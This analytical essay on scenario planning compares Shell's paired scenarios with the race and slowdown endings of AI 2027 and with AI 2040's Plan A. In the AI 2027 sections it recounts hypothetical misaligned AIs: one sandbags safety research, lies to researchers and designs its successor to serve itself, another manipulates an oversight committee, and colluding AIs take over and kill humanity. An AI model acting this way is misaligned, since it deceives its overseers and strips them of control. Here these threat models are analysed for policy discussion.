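The 1992 pair, New Frontiers and Barricades, is a good example of the form. By then countries were lowering economic barriers, freeing their markets and adopting new technology so quickly that many people thought the process was unstoppable. Shell's planners came to call these trends TINA, for "There Is No Alternative". The world embraces them in New Frontiers and resists them in Barricades.

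An oil company would face very different conditions in the two worlds. If countries open up, it can bid for oil and gas fields that governments used to keep for their own companies, build pipelines across borders and sell to customers who are getting richer. All its competitors can do the same, which will hold down its profits. If countries close, the company loses access to some fields and may have to accept worse terms on others. If a pipeline crosses three countries, any of their governments could shut it. But the company's existing refineries in protected markets may be worth more.

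Suppose that such a company is considering a gas project in a country that has just begun to admit foreign investors. It can build the whole project now, build a small first stage with the right to expand later, or stay out. The figures here are invented, and show what the company would gain or lose over the life of the project:

| Strategy | New Frontiers | Barricades | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
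| Build everything now | Gains $3 billion | Loses $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Build a first stage | Gains $1.8 billion | Loses $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Stay out | Nothing | Nothing | $3 billion |

Regret is the difference between what a strategy earns in a given world and what the best strategy for that world would have earned. If the company builds only the first stage and the world opens, it makes $1.8 billion when it could have made $3 billion, so its regret is $1.2 billion. Building only the first stage is the one choice that avoids large regret in both worlds, although it is not the best choice in either.

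Planners call a strategy like this robust. Cornelius and colleagues say that no single strategy can perform best in every scenario, so a company needs another way to choose, such as betting on the most probable scenario or preserving flexibility. They recommend combining scenarios with real options analysis, which puts a value on the right to invest more later. In the example, the first stage is worth building mainly because it comes with the right to expand, and the scenarios help managers decide what to watch for before expanding.

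However, refusing to say which world is likelier could lead the company to choose the wrong investment. If it thought the chance of New Frontiers was above about 59%, building everything at once would earn more on average than building in stages. If it thought the chance was below one in seven, it should stay out. A company with no view will tend to choose the small first stage, which may be prudent or may just be a habit of avoiding commitment. Oil companies eventually have to commit, because they can't leave a refinery half built while they wait.

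Shell had no control over whether the world would open or close, so this was a chance branch, as the river was for the town council. The decision that mattered was Shell's own investment strategy, which neither scenario included.

### The worlds that Shell left behind

Shell published many more sets, most of them pairs:

| Year | Scenarios | What divides them |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Global Mercantilism; Sustainable World | Rivalry between trading regions, or strict environmental treaties |
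| 1995 | Just Do It!; Da Wo | Individual initiative, or trust and an active government |
| 1998 | The New Game; People Power | New global institutions, or the demands of richer and better-educated citizens |
| 2001 | Business Class; Prism | A connected global elite, or lasting differences of culture |
| 2005 | Low Trust Globalization; Open Doors; Flags | Which of efficiency, social cohesion and security a society gives up |
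| 2008 | Scramble; Blueprints | Late or early action on energy and climate |
| 2013 | Mountains; Oceans | Strong governments, or market forces and more widely spread power |

The 2005 set has three scenarios, but Wack's objection to three doesn't apply to it. In each scenario, two of the three aims are pursued at the expense of the third, so none of the scenarios is in the middle.

The planners treated the two worlds in a pair as equals, but they sometimes built the next pair on one and dropped the other. Cornelius and colleagues explain that the 1995 scenarios built on New Frontiers. The planners now assumed that the world would embrace globalization and asked which way of embracing it would succeed best. The 1998 scenarios built on Just Do It!, which the planners had come to regard as the only successful kind of response.

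In 1999, violent protests disrupted a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle, and trade negotiations broke down. This was hard to reconcile with either of the 1998 scenarios. Seven years earlier, Shell had described a world that resisted globalization in its Barricades scenario, but the 1998 set did not include one. Cornelius and colleagues list the backlash against globalization among the developments whose importance Shell had underestimated.

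It made sense to update the scenarios as evidence came in, and by 1995 the evidence did favor New Frontiers. But such updates can gradually turn a series of pairs into a single forecast, even when every pair is balanced. The questions Shell's planners stopped asking are therefore a guide to what they expected.

### Backing Blueprints

Shell broke with neutrality more openly in its 2008 pair, Scramble and Blueprints. Both scenarios looked ahead to 2050 and were based on three "hard truths": demand for energy was surging, supply would struggle to keep up, and climate change was a pressing reality. In Scramble, governments rush to secure fuel for their own countries. They do little to restrain demand until supplies run short, and little about the climate until floods and storms force them to act. In Blueprints, cities and other local groups try out policies, coalitions of people with overlapping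 interests spread the successful ones, and governments eventually agree on incentives for cleaner energy.

According to Shell's history, the company "almost always" refrains from saying which future would be better for the world, but in 2008 it publicly supported the basic outcomes of Blueprints. Its then chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, announced that these would produce a more sustainable future. Some people at Shell, including some on the scenario team, thought the company should stay neutral. Jeremy Bentham, who led the team, admitted that "backing Blueprints was controversial", but argued that a more sustainable world was a better place to do business.

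Van der Veer said which world he preferred, whereas Wack in 1972 had said which one he expected. A company can prefer Blueprints and still check that its refineries would survive Scramble, and Shell says it aims to succeed in any future. But employees may find it hard to take a scenario seriously once the chief executive has said he hopes it won't happen. Wilkinson and Kupers warn against pairing a good future with a bad one because, they say, there is nothing to learn from the good one and nobody wants to explore the bad one.

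The preference also makes this a branch that Shell could try to influence. In Blueprints, businesses lobby governments for clear regulation, and Shell already lobbied governments. It could not bring about Blueprints alone, but a public endorsement from its chief executive was one way to push in that direction. In the 1970s, Wack's team had warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming shortage, and concluded from the discussions that these governments would react only after the fact. This was one of the planners' reasons for dropping the B scenarios. So Shell had to find out how much of the future lay outside its control, partly by trying to change it.

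Shell favoured one of the two scenarios, but that did not protect the pair from errors they shared. The team had quantified both with a detailed model of the world energy system. Wilkinson and Kupers count at least three major events in the next few years that did not fit the model: the financial crisis of 2008, the American shale gas boom, and Germany's decision to speed up its move to renewable energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The shale boom fit especially badly because both scenarios assumed that supply would struggle.

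In 2018 Shell added Sky, a normative climate scenario. Testing an investment against Sky shows a company whether the investment would survive if people reached the climate goal, while testing it against Barricades shows whether it would survive trouble that might arrive without anyone wanting it. Readers of a mixed set need to know which scenarios start from the present and which from a target. This applies to the three scenarios in Shell's 2025 set, Surge, Archipelagos and Horizon.

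### Scenarios in Shell's interest

Andersson doubts that the scenarios were ever neutral. She argues that Shell took them up because OPEC and the Club of Rome had begun to describe oil as a limited resource. OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, wanted prices to reflect that the oil would run out. The Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* appeared in 1972. In her account, the main purpose of the scenarios was to project a future for oil beyond such limits, with multinational companies as guardians of the world's stability. In set after set, she finds the same contrast between a harmonious world organized around markets and a world of decline dominated by states.

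Andersson has some strong evidence from the archive. Shell's planners studied the divisions within OPEC partly to exploit them, and their work steered the company toward exploration in countries outside OPEC. A 1979 planning document on large industrial projects discusses how to find out where Shell could overcome resistance and how to mobilize supporters, even if people might regard this as manipulative. The scenario papers contain almost nothing about the effects of carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. Andersson does not accuse the scenario team of spreading doubt about climate change, and says the archive neither supports nor rules out that charge.

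Former Shell people describe the practice quite differently from Andersson, although Wilkinson and Kupers were not answering Andersson's article, which appeared eight years after they wrote. In their account, the scenarios got managers to question the company's official view of the future, and the planners generally avoided stating preferences. *Scenarios over 50 years* (2022), by a former chief economist of Shell, describes intensive discussions before he joined the company about OPEC, prices and possible interruptions to supply. This suggests that people at Shell were seriously worried about running short of oil to sell, whatever they thought about the company's public image.

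The timing partly supports the planners' account. According to Cornelius and colleagues, Shell circulated its scenarios only internally in the 1970s and 1980s, so they couldn't do much for its reputation with the public. But Wack showed the early scenarios to the British prime minister, Edward Heath, and to the US State Department, who were a more useful audience for an oil company than the public. The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem. Shell needed to know what OPEC would do and wanted governments to see OPEC as the problem, and an accurate analysis would serve both purposes.

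Andersson's contrast between good markets and bad states fits Shell's earlier scenarios better than its later ones. In Blueprints, the future Shell preferred, public policy drives much of the change. In the 2013 pair, market forces shape the energy system in Oceans and lead to dramatic climate change, while strong governments in Mountains moderate emissions. Those governments do so with plentiful natural gas and carbon capture, which would suit a company that sells gas.

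Wilkinson and Kupers also give some evidence for Andersson's side. They write that Shell has used its scenarios to liven up speeches, build contacts with campaign groups and gain access to governments and owners of oil and gas. Since 1992 it has released shorter public versions, after waiting long enough to gain a competitive advantage from the full ones. The public versions presumably leave out the investment decisions that Shell tested against the two worlds.

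## AI 2027: one story and a committee vote

Shell's planners left the company's own decision out of their scenarios. The main event in *AI 2027* is a decision, a committee vote on whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers. In one ending nearly everyone is dead by mid-2030, and in the other people are settling the solar system.

The five authors started from the present and worked forward one period at a time, asking "what would happen next". They repeatedly reached an ending, discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis around a table, and on comments from more than a hundred readers. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the material to make it more engaging.

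Kokotajlo, the lead author, had tried something similar on his own in 2021. In an introduction reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he recalls that he had intended to continue his predictions up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. He "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

### The story up to October 2027

The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, with competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps to build the next. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, meaning that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. It reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when OpenBrain makes roughly a year's worth of progress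 every week.

China merges its best researchers into one project under another fictional company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the files of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. China still trails after the theft because it has only about 10% of the world's AI computing power, while American companies have 70%. By August DeepCent is two months behind. American officials draw up plans to hand the data centers of other American companies to OpenBrain, to attack Chinese data centers and to negotiate an arms control treaty. China also wants a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

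In September, OpenBrain finishes Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, because OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profits and complies with regulations only because he must. Agent-4's job includes designing its successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

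Readers learn all this from the narrator, but OpenBrain's staff have only hints. Tests suggest that Agent-4 may be doing some safety research badly on purpose. Tools for examining its internal workings indicate that it is thinking about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. But these tools often raise false alarms, and any one oddity could be harmless. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which would design a new system that people can understand, even if that system is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but they worry about DeepCent.

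In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already uneasy about how powerful OpenBrain has become, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and company leaders.

The vote depends on several earlier events, any of which could have gone differently. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. If nobody had, there would have been no memo to leak, and without the leak there would probably have been no committee. A reader who expects AI companies to miss the warning signs will think the real world is unlikely to reach this branch point.

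### Six to four, twice

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that everything is moving too fast, that the whole project now depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. They have also deliberately built misaligned models as an experiment and found that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably detect or correct one. This is good evidence that the company could have a misaligned model without knowing it, but not that it does.

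Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. Some add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data center with Agent-3 watching it. Their main argument is that DeepCent, the Chinese project, is only two months behind, so a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. Both options seem extreme and unlikely.

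OpenBrain's chief executive, who is only pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring while the company continued at almost full speed.

Then the committee votes, and readers of the website choose which result to follow. In the race ending, the members vote 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 internally. In the slowdown ending, they vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. If the same ten people vote in both, only two need to change sides to reverse the result. AI 2027 doesn't identify those two. It attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but the public is just as angry, and the White House just as nervous, before the race vote. Nothing in the shared story explains why the vote goes one way rather than the other. That is reasonable for a comparison of consequences, just as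 a council's planners can compare building a wall with not building one without explaining why each councillor voted as they did.

The two decisions differ less than their names suggest. If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain adopts something like the chief executive's compromise, revising the model's rulebook and retraining it a little. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first restricts how the copies of Agent-4 communicate, then investigates, and shuts the model down only after finding stronger evidence. At the time of the vote, the main practical difference is whether anyone with authority keeps looking for the problem.

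In the river town, the cost of each decision depended on whether the river flooded. Here the comparable unknown is whether Agent-4 is misaligned, and the authors settle it before the branch point:

| Committee | Agent-4 | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Misaligned | Race |
| Slows down | Misaligned | Slowdown |
| Continues | Trustworthy | None |
| Slows down | Trustworthy | None |

In the third row, OpenBrain would keep its lead and avoid the takeover. In the fourth, it would give up its lead for very little. The members who vote to continue are presumably betting on the third row. AI 2027 reports that most of the people its authors have talked to at leading AI companies also don't expect to need a slowdown. The two endings show what the vote would do if the safety researchers were right about Agent-4, but not how likely the researchers are to be right, which is what the committee is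 really arguing about.

### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain announces extra safety measures, which make the warning signs go away without fixing the problem. Agent-4 keeps designing Agent-5, more carefully than before. About ten of OpenBrain's alignment researchers (specialists in giving AI the intended goals) have access to the project, and they rely on Agent-3 for help. Agent-4 can't yet sort out its own jumble of drives, so it gives Agent-5 the one simple goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

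OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, after some debate. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people, and it makes sure that the committee sees reassuring evidence but nothing alarming. The committee is delighted at the prospect of beating China and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

That same month, the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. China is now three months behind, and his own safety researchers have frightened him. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he nods. AI 2027 covers the episode in two short paragraphs, but it is as clear a decision as the committee's vote, and the President could have made it differently on his own.

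By late December the most powerful people in Washington consult Agent-5 for hours a day. The narrator says December was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. So even in the race ending, people could still change course for two months after the October vote. The committee could refuse to give Agent-5 more power, or the President could accept the treaty, although by then Agent-5 is shaping much of the evidence they would use to decide.

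In 2028 Agent-5 manages the economy so well that people who lose their jobs are happy about it, and the researchers who predicted disaster are mocked. DeepCent's newest model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, and it reaches an understanding with Agent-5 at the expense of the humans on both sides. Each AI persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI directs the construction of factories and robots. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

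The arms race ends in 2029 with an agreement to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two misaligned AIs, though both governments believe it will serve their countries. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and most people assume that the alignment problem has been solved. By 2030, however, the robot economy has no room left to grow except on the land where people live. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its robots then colonize space.

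After the first few months, no human decision in this ending changes much. AI 2027 argues that the plot does not depend on superhuman persuasion and would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible for the early steps, since the committee already wants to believe that its AI is safe. It is harder to believe for the later steps, when both countries' armed forces hand their weapons over to AI.

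### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it roughly five times as much alignment expertise as before. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies, and work out that it has been hiding important discoveries about how AI systems work so that it can use them to control its successor. These findings persuade OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

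Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, because its training is much the same, but the researchers would quickly notice any serious plotting. It also speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

By November 2027 OpenBrain is losing its lead. The President responds by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. According to a footnote, this works only because the other companies' leaders cooperate. They accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a place in the merged project.

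The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some of them fantasize about taking over the world, which may be possible for anyone who commands an army of obedient superintelligences. Nobody tries, some because they have a conscience and others because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The members agree to let one another read all their conversations with the AI, so that no one can plot with its help.

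In December China wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator like the nuclear inspectorate. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to check compliance, but neither government wants to look weak and neither is convinced that the checks would catch cheating. The two governments do nothing, and war doesn't break out.

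In January 2028, the researchers achieve the decisive technical success, a training method that produces the intended goals. They find it in about a month by reading the reasoning of one misaligned model after another, and the result is Safer-2. The Chinese government suspects that its own model is misaligned but fears falling further behind, so it chooses a quick fix. The fix seems promising to everyone in the room but doesn't work.

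In February, four months after the committee voted to slow down, the President asks the next model, Safer-3, for advice. It lays out three strategies: hold back and let China get ahead, race as hard as possible, or make a deal. It warns that racing could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. He chooses to resume racing anyway, a strategy AI 2027 labels "We win, they lose". The reasoning is that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

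OpenBrain completes Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April. The human researchers can no longer keep up, and AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments they rely on. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The committee rejected that argument 6–4 in October, but this time OpenBrain acts on it without a vote. In the race ending, trusting the AI under pressure from China leads to extinction. In this ending, it turns out well because Safer-4 is aligned, which its overseers believe but cannot confirm.

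In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. It and Safer-4 divide up the resources of space, with the larger share going to Safer-4, and draft a peace treaty for the public that conceals the bargain. To enforce it they design a new AI that will run on both countries' chips, called Consensus-1 as in the race ending. AI 2027 uses almost the same plot device in both endings, but in the race ending both AIs are misaligned, whereas in the slowdown ending Safer-4 is on the American side and reports the whole conversation to the White House.

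The Vice President wins the election in November. Prosperity follows, along with extreme wealth inequality. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, and elections follow. Most countries join a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious US control".

AI 2027 acknowledges that a lot has to go right in this ending. It describes the ending as its authors' best guess at how people might "muddle through" with luck, rude awakenings, changes of course, hard technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. The October vote allows time for this, but it doesn't make rival executives cooperate, stop China from attacking or produce a training method that works. People disagree about whether it is realistic for all of these to go well.

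### Who ends up in charge

The slowdown ending closes with rockets taking off, but it leaves open whether the Oversight Committee will give up its power. An appendix to *AI 2027* takes up this question. The committee controls the AIs, which gives it more power than any elected body. *AI 2027* doesn't expect this to last, because sooner or later the public will understand the situation and demand that the committee hand its power to democratic institutions. The committee will then either do so or use the AIs to end democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members.

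AI 2027 gives reasons to expect each. Some committee members may sincerely want power to be widely shared, and they could alert Congress or the press. If the committee is divided, it can't turn the AIs against Congress, so control might pass to Congress and eventually back to the public. A larger group is also more likely to include people who care about outsiders.

On the other side, some powerful people have no moral objection to seizing power. Others have done illegal or unethical things to gain power and may fear that a superintelligent investigator will find out. The AI could also give them the easiest route to dictatorship in history, with little risk, no violence and perhaps even elections that they always win.

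AI 2027 says "Both futures are plausible" and doesn't choose between them. In its account, the committee members would probably have fought this out among themselves in 2028 and would know the result by 2030, even if nobody outside the committee did. If the committee kept its power, it could probably keep it indefinitely.

The slowdown ending therefore covers two very different futures, a recovered democracy and a permanent dictatorship. AI 2027 describes this second branch point but doesn't write it out as a story, and readers miss it if they treat the set as a choice between death and a happy ending. The October vote decides whether people survive but not who rules them, and slowing down leads the government to put far more computing power under one small group's control.

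### Written second

The authors finished the race ending first. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending and wrote what seemed most plausible at each step. They added the other branch, which went through several versions, because they also wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end". It begins at the same point, with the same misaligned model and concentration of power.

AI 2027's race ending describes what its authors thought would happen next, so it is close to a conditional forecast of what follows from one committee vote. They wrote the slowdown ending to answer a different question, which was what would be most likely to leave humans in control, given where the story had got to. That ending describes the most likely route to a good result after a vote to slow down, rather than the most likely result of that vote. A forecast of the most likely result could be much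 gloomier. For example, the new training method might take a year to find, or China might attack in December. The slowdown ending therefore gives little indication of how often a slowdown would fail.

The website says the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The appendices add that the slowdown ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and that the authors don't endorse many of the choices in either branch. But they do take a side on the vote, writing, "we think that the 'slowdown' choice is better than the 'race' choice".

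These statements are consistent, because someone can believe that the committee should vote to slow down and still think it reckless to give one company half of the world's AI computing power and then race China. The group's later recommendations, in *AI 2040*, include spreading power across more companies and countries, Axios reported. That is nearly the opposite of what the President does in the slowdown ending. But the disclaimer applies much better to what follows the vote than to the vote itself, so critics who read the scenario as advocacy have some evidence.

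The authors also wanted to hear from people more optimistic than themselves. They write that many, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and ask the companies to set out their own version in a ten-page scenario. They explored many other branches while writing and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best of other people's alternatives.

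The AI Futures Project later wrote its own alternative, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, because by the start of 2026 several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain shuts down its most capable model after learning that the model is misaligned. The original story serves here as a baseline, much like Kahn and Wiener's standard world, from which the group can change one or two assumptions at a time.

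### The year in the title

On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the *AI 2027* website "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, gives every other year less, and thinks it equally likely to come before or after the end of 2030. Then 2027 is her most likely year, but she also thinks there is an 85% chance that it will be some other year. Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection was likewise more likely than any other single projection but still unlikely to come true. A title with a year in it makes this harder to remember, but 2027 ending without a superintelligence would not by itself show that the forecast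 was bad.

The speed of events may matter more to the plot than their date. During the story's 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. AI 2027 gives this pace as roughly a median guess but treats one up to five times slower or faster as plausible, so the change could take five years or about ten weeks. In ten weeks, the White House might not manage to set up a committee. Five years would give OpenBrain's researchers time for many more tests of Agent-4 before anybody had to vote, and the two governments would have longer to negotiate.

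## Scenario writers who state their recommendation

Some people at Shell objected when the company backed Blueprints, and AI 2027 took a side on the committee's vote while saying that it recommended nothing. In both cases, the people involved seem to have felt that scenario writers should not campaign. But if a branch depends on a policy, a writer can openly say which branch she wants, argue for it, and use the others to show what happens without that policy. South Africans did something like this in the last years of apartheid, and the AI Futures Project did it in July 2026.

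### South Africa's roads and flamingos

In the mid-1980s Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, began presenting two futures to South African audiences. They branched on whether the white minority government would negotiate with its opponents. On the High Road it did, and the country reached a political settlement. On the Low Road it refused, and the country slid toward civil war. The names made Sunter's preference clear.

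In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela, and negotiations followed. Sunter may have helped prepare white voters for these changes. But sanctions, years of unrest and the end of the Cold War also pushed the government toward them, so the fact that they came after his scenarios is poor evidence that the scenarios changed government policy.

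The next South African set came from a project that the country's left-wing opposition had started and that Adam Kahane agreed to oversee while he was still at Shell (Kahane, 2018, *Transformative Scenario Planning*). In the early 1990s Kahane ran the London department that worked social, political, economic and technological questions into Shell's scenarios, according to Reos Partners, the consulting firm he later helped to found.

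The team met for three workshops in 1991 and 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference center outside Cape Town. The team included politicians, activists, academics and business people from both sides of the conflict. Kahane remembers a participant named Liebenberg calmly summarizing the views of a sworn enemy, starting with "The illegitimate, racist regime in Pretoria".

They agreed on four stories about the years 1992 to 2002, which Reos Partners summarizes. The first three go wrong at different points:

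| Scenario | What happens | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | The white government refuses to negotiate | The white government |
| Lame Duck | A settlement ties the new government's hands, and change is slow | The negotiators on both sides |
| Icarus | A new government without such limits overspends and crashes the economy | The new government |
| Flight of the Flamingos | A settlement and sustainable policies bring growth and democracy | All of them |

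Reos Partners calls the first three "dark prophecies" and the last a "bright vision" to work toward. This set depends on three decisions, each made by a different group, whereas Sunter's depended on one. The opposition could expect to win power once everyone had the vote, so Icarus was partly a warning about its own future government. People are more likely to believe a recommendation when those making it admit that their own side could cause a bad outcome.

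The ANC won South Africa's first democratic election in 1994, and its government was careful with public money. This roughly matched the Flamingos scenario, and the warning in Icarus may have helped. But the government had also inherited large debts and needed foreign investors, which would have made it cautious anyway. Mind Tools, a management training company, points out that the scenarios had little research or quantification behind them, so a finance minister could not have learned from Icarus how much spending was too much. The project probably did more to get enemies talking than to settle any particular policy. Kahane says only that the team wanted stories that could stimulate debate about what needed to be done.

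### A good ending that the authors endorse

In April 2025 a reader of *AI 2027* asked for a good ending that its authors would endorse, and they promised to make recommendations later. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, and said in its announcement that it had spent most of its time on the work for a year. *Plan A* is 90 pages long, plus supplements. Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, started the project and had the final say on its content, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers. Kokotajlo is one of the five other authors.

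The authors recommend carrying out the plan in their story, but they present its effects as predictions. They wrote the story to publicly test their proposal with what they call scenario scrutiny, which involves trying to write a detailed and plausible account of a proposal succeeding. They argue that most proposals for AI policy fail this test.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains the rule the writers followed. They assume that the American government makes only good choices, while every other government behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America when it has reason to.

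In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes that the United States and China regulate it together. China's leaders accept because they share American worries about lost jobs and uncontrollable AI, and because they are losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

Neither government trusts the other, so they begin with crude measures that both can check. Chip makers and the owners of large data centers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies may keep running their existing models, but nobody may train a new one. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

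Research starts again in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. These include governments slowing progress whenever they need time to be sure of safety. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, but keep customers' conversations private. Governments also let companies in many countries catch up, so that a few chief executives don't control large numbers of genius-level AIs.

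The fourth principle, reversibility, addresses a problem that the other three create. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so if the deal broke down, the countries would race with far more of it than before. They therefore arrange to destroy the new computers if the deal fails. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each would struggle to defend them against the other.

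By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field. The countries stop there for about five years while enormous numbers of these AIs work under guard on the alignment problem. In 2040 people hand some government powers to AIs they have learned to trust, and a careful approach to superintelligence begins. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived around 2030.

### The plans that lead back to AI 2027

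Plan A has four alternatives at the 2029 decision. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead over China to gain a few months for safety work. A variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. In Plan B, the government merges the main American projects into one that the president controls, and sabotages China's projects to gain more time. In Plan S, countries halt frontier development indefinitely.

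The story for Plan D breaks off and directs readers to AI 2027's race ending, and the story for Plan C directs them to its slowdown ending. The authors call Plan D "atrocious" and Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". On this view, both options before OpenBrain's committee were mistakes, and the slowdown ending, which they had added in 2025 to show how things could go better, is now a warning too.

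One of the authors, Eli Lifland, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto reproduces his figures, along with the range of odds that five of the authors give for each plan actually happening:

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
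|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B, sabotage | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, burn the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D, race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C and D. Much of the difference comes from time, since he expects safety researchers to put in about 200 researcher-years under Plan D and about a million under Plan A.

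Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of an AI takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. The lowest estimate any author gives for Plan A is 19%. If the figures are comparable, Greenblatt can't expect Plan A to reduce the risk by much, so his case for it has to rest mainly on concerns about war or dictatorship, or on the chance that he is wrong.

Lifland's table omits Plan S, although the authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A. They prefer Plan A because they expect a complete halt to break down eventually, perhaps within about a decade. By then, researchers would have learned less about alignment because they would have had only older models to study.

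All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely path. 80,000 Hours reports 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", an outcome slightly easier to meet than the one in the table. Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare. On any of these figures, the authors expect governments not to follow their advice.

Giving the recommendation can still make sense. Suppose a long campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A. On Lifland's figures, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by almost half a percentage point, which is a lot if everyone's life is at stake. The calculation looks worse if the campaign frightens a government into sabotaging China without slowing down at home, an outcome the authors worry about.

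They also don't claim that Plan A is safe. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it, and compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Greenblatt (2025) had earlier described a range of plans, from A to E, and put the risk of a takeover at 7% under strong international cooperation and 75% when hardly anyone made an effort. His plans differ mostly in how much governments and companies are willing to do, so a president could choose among them, but a safety researcher at an AI company would have to work within whichever one was in effect.

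### The committee and the treaty

Both scenarios turn on a decision to slow down, but the decisions are very different:

| | AI 2027's vote | Plan A's deal |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ten company leaders and officials | The American president and the Chinese government, then most other countries |
| When | October 2027, after AI has overtaken human researchers | 2029, before AI has automated coding |
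| What they know | One particular model may be plotting | Powerful AI is coming, and several episodes have alarmed them |
| How long they can change course | About two months if they continue | Until about 2040 |

Plan A's decision comes later than AI 2027's, but at an earlier stage of the technology. In the Plan D story, AI automates coding in early 2030 and surpasses human AI researchers by the middle of that year, so people would still be doing most of the work when a deal was made in 2029, and they wouldn't have to outwit an AI like Agent-4 to carry it out.

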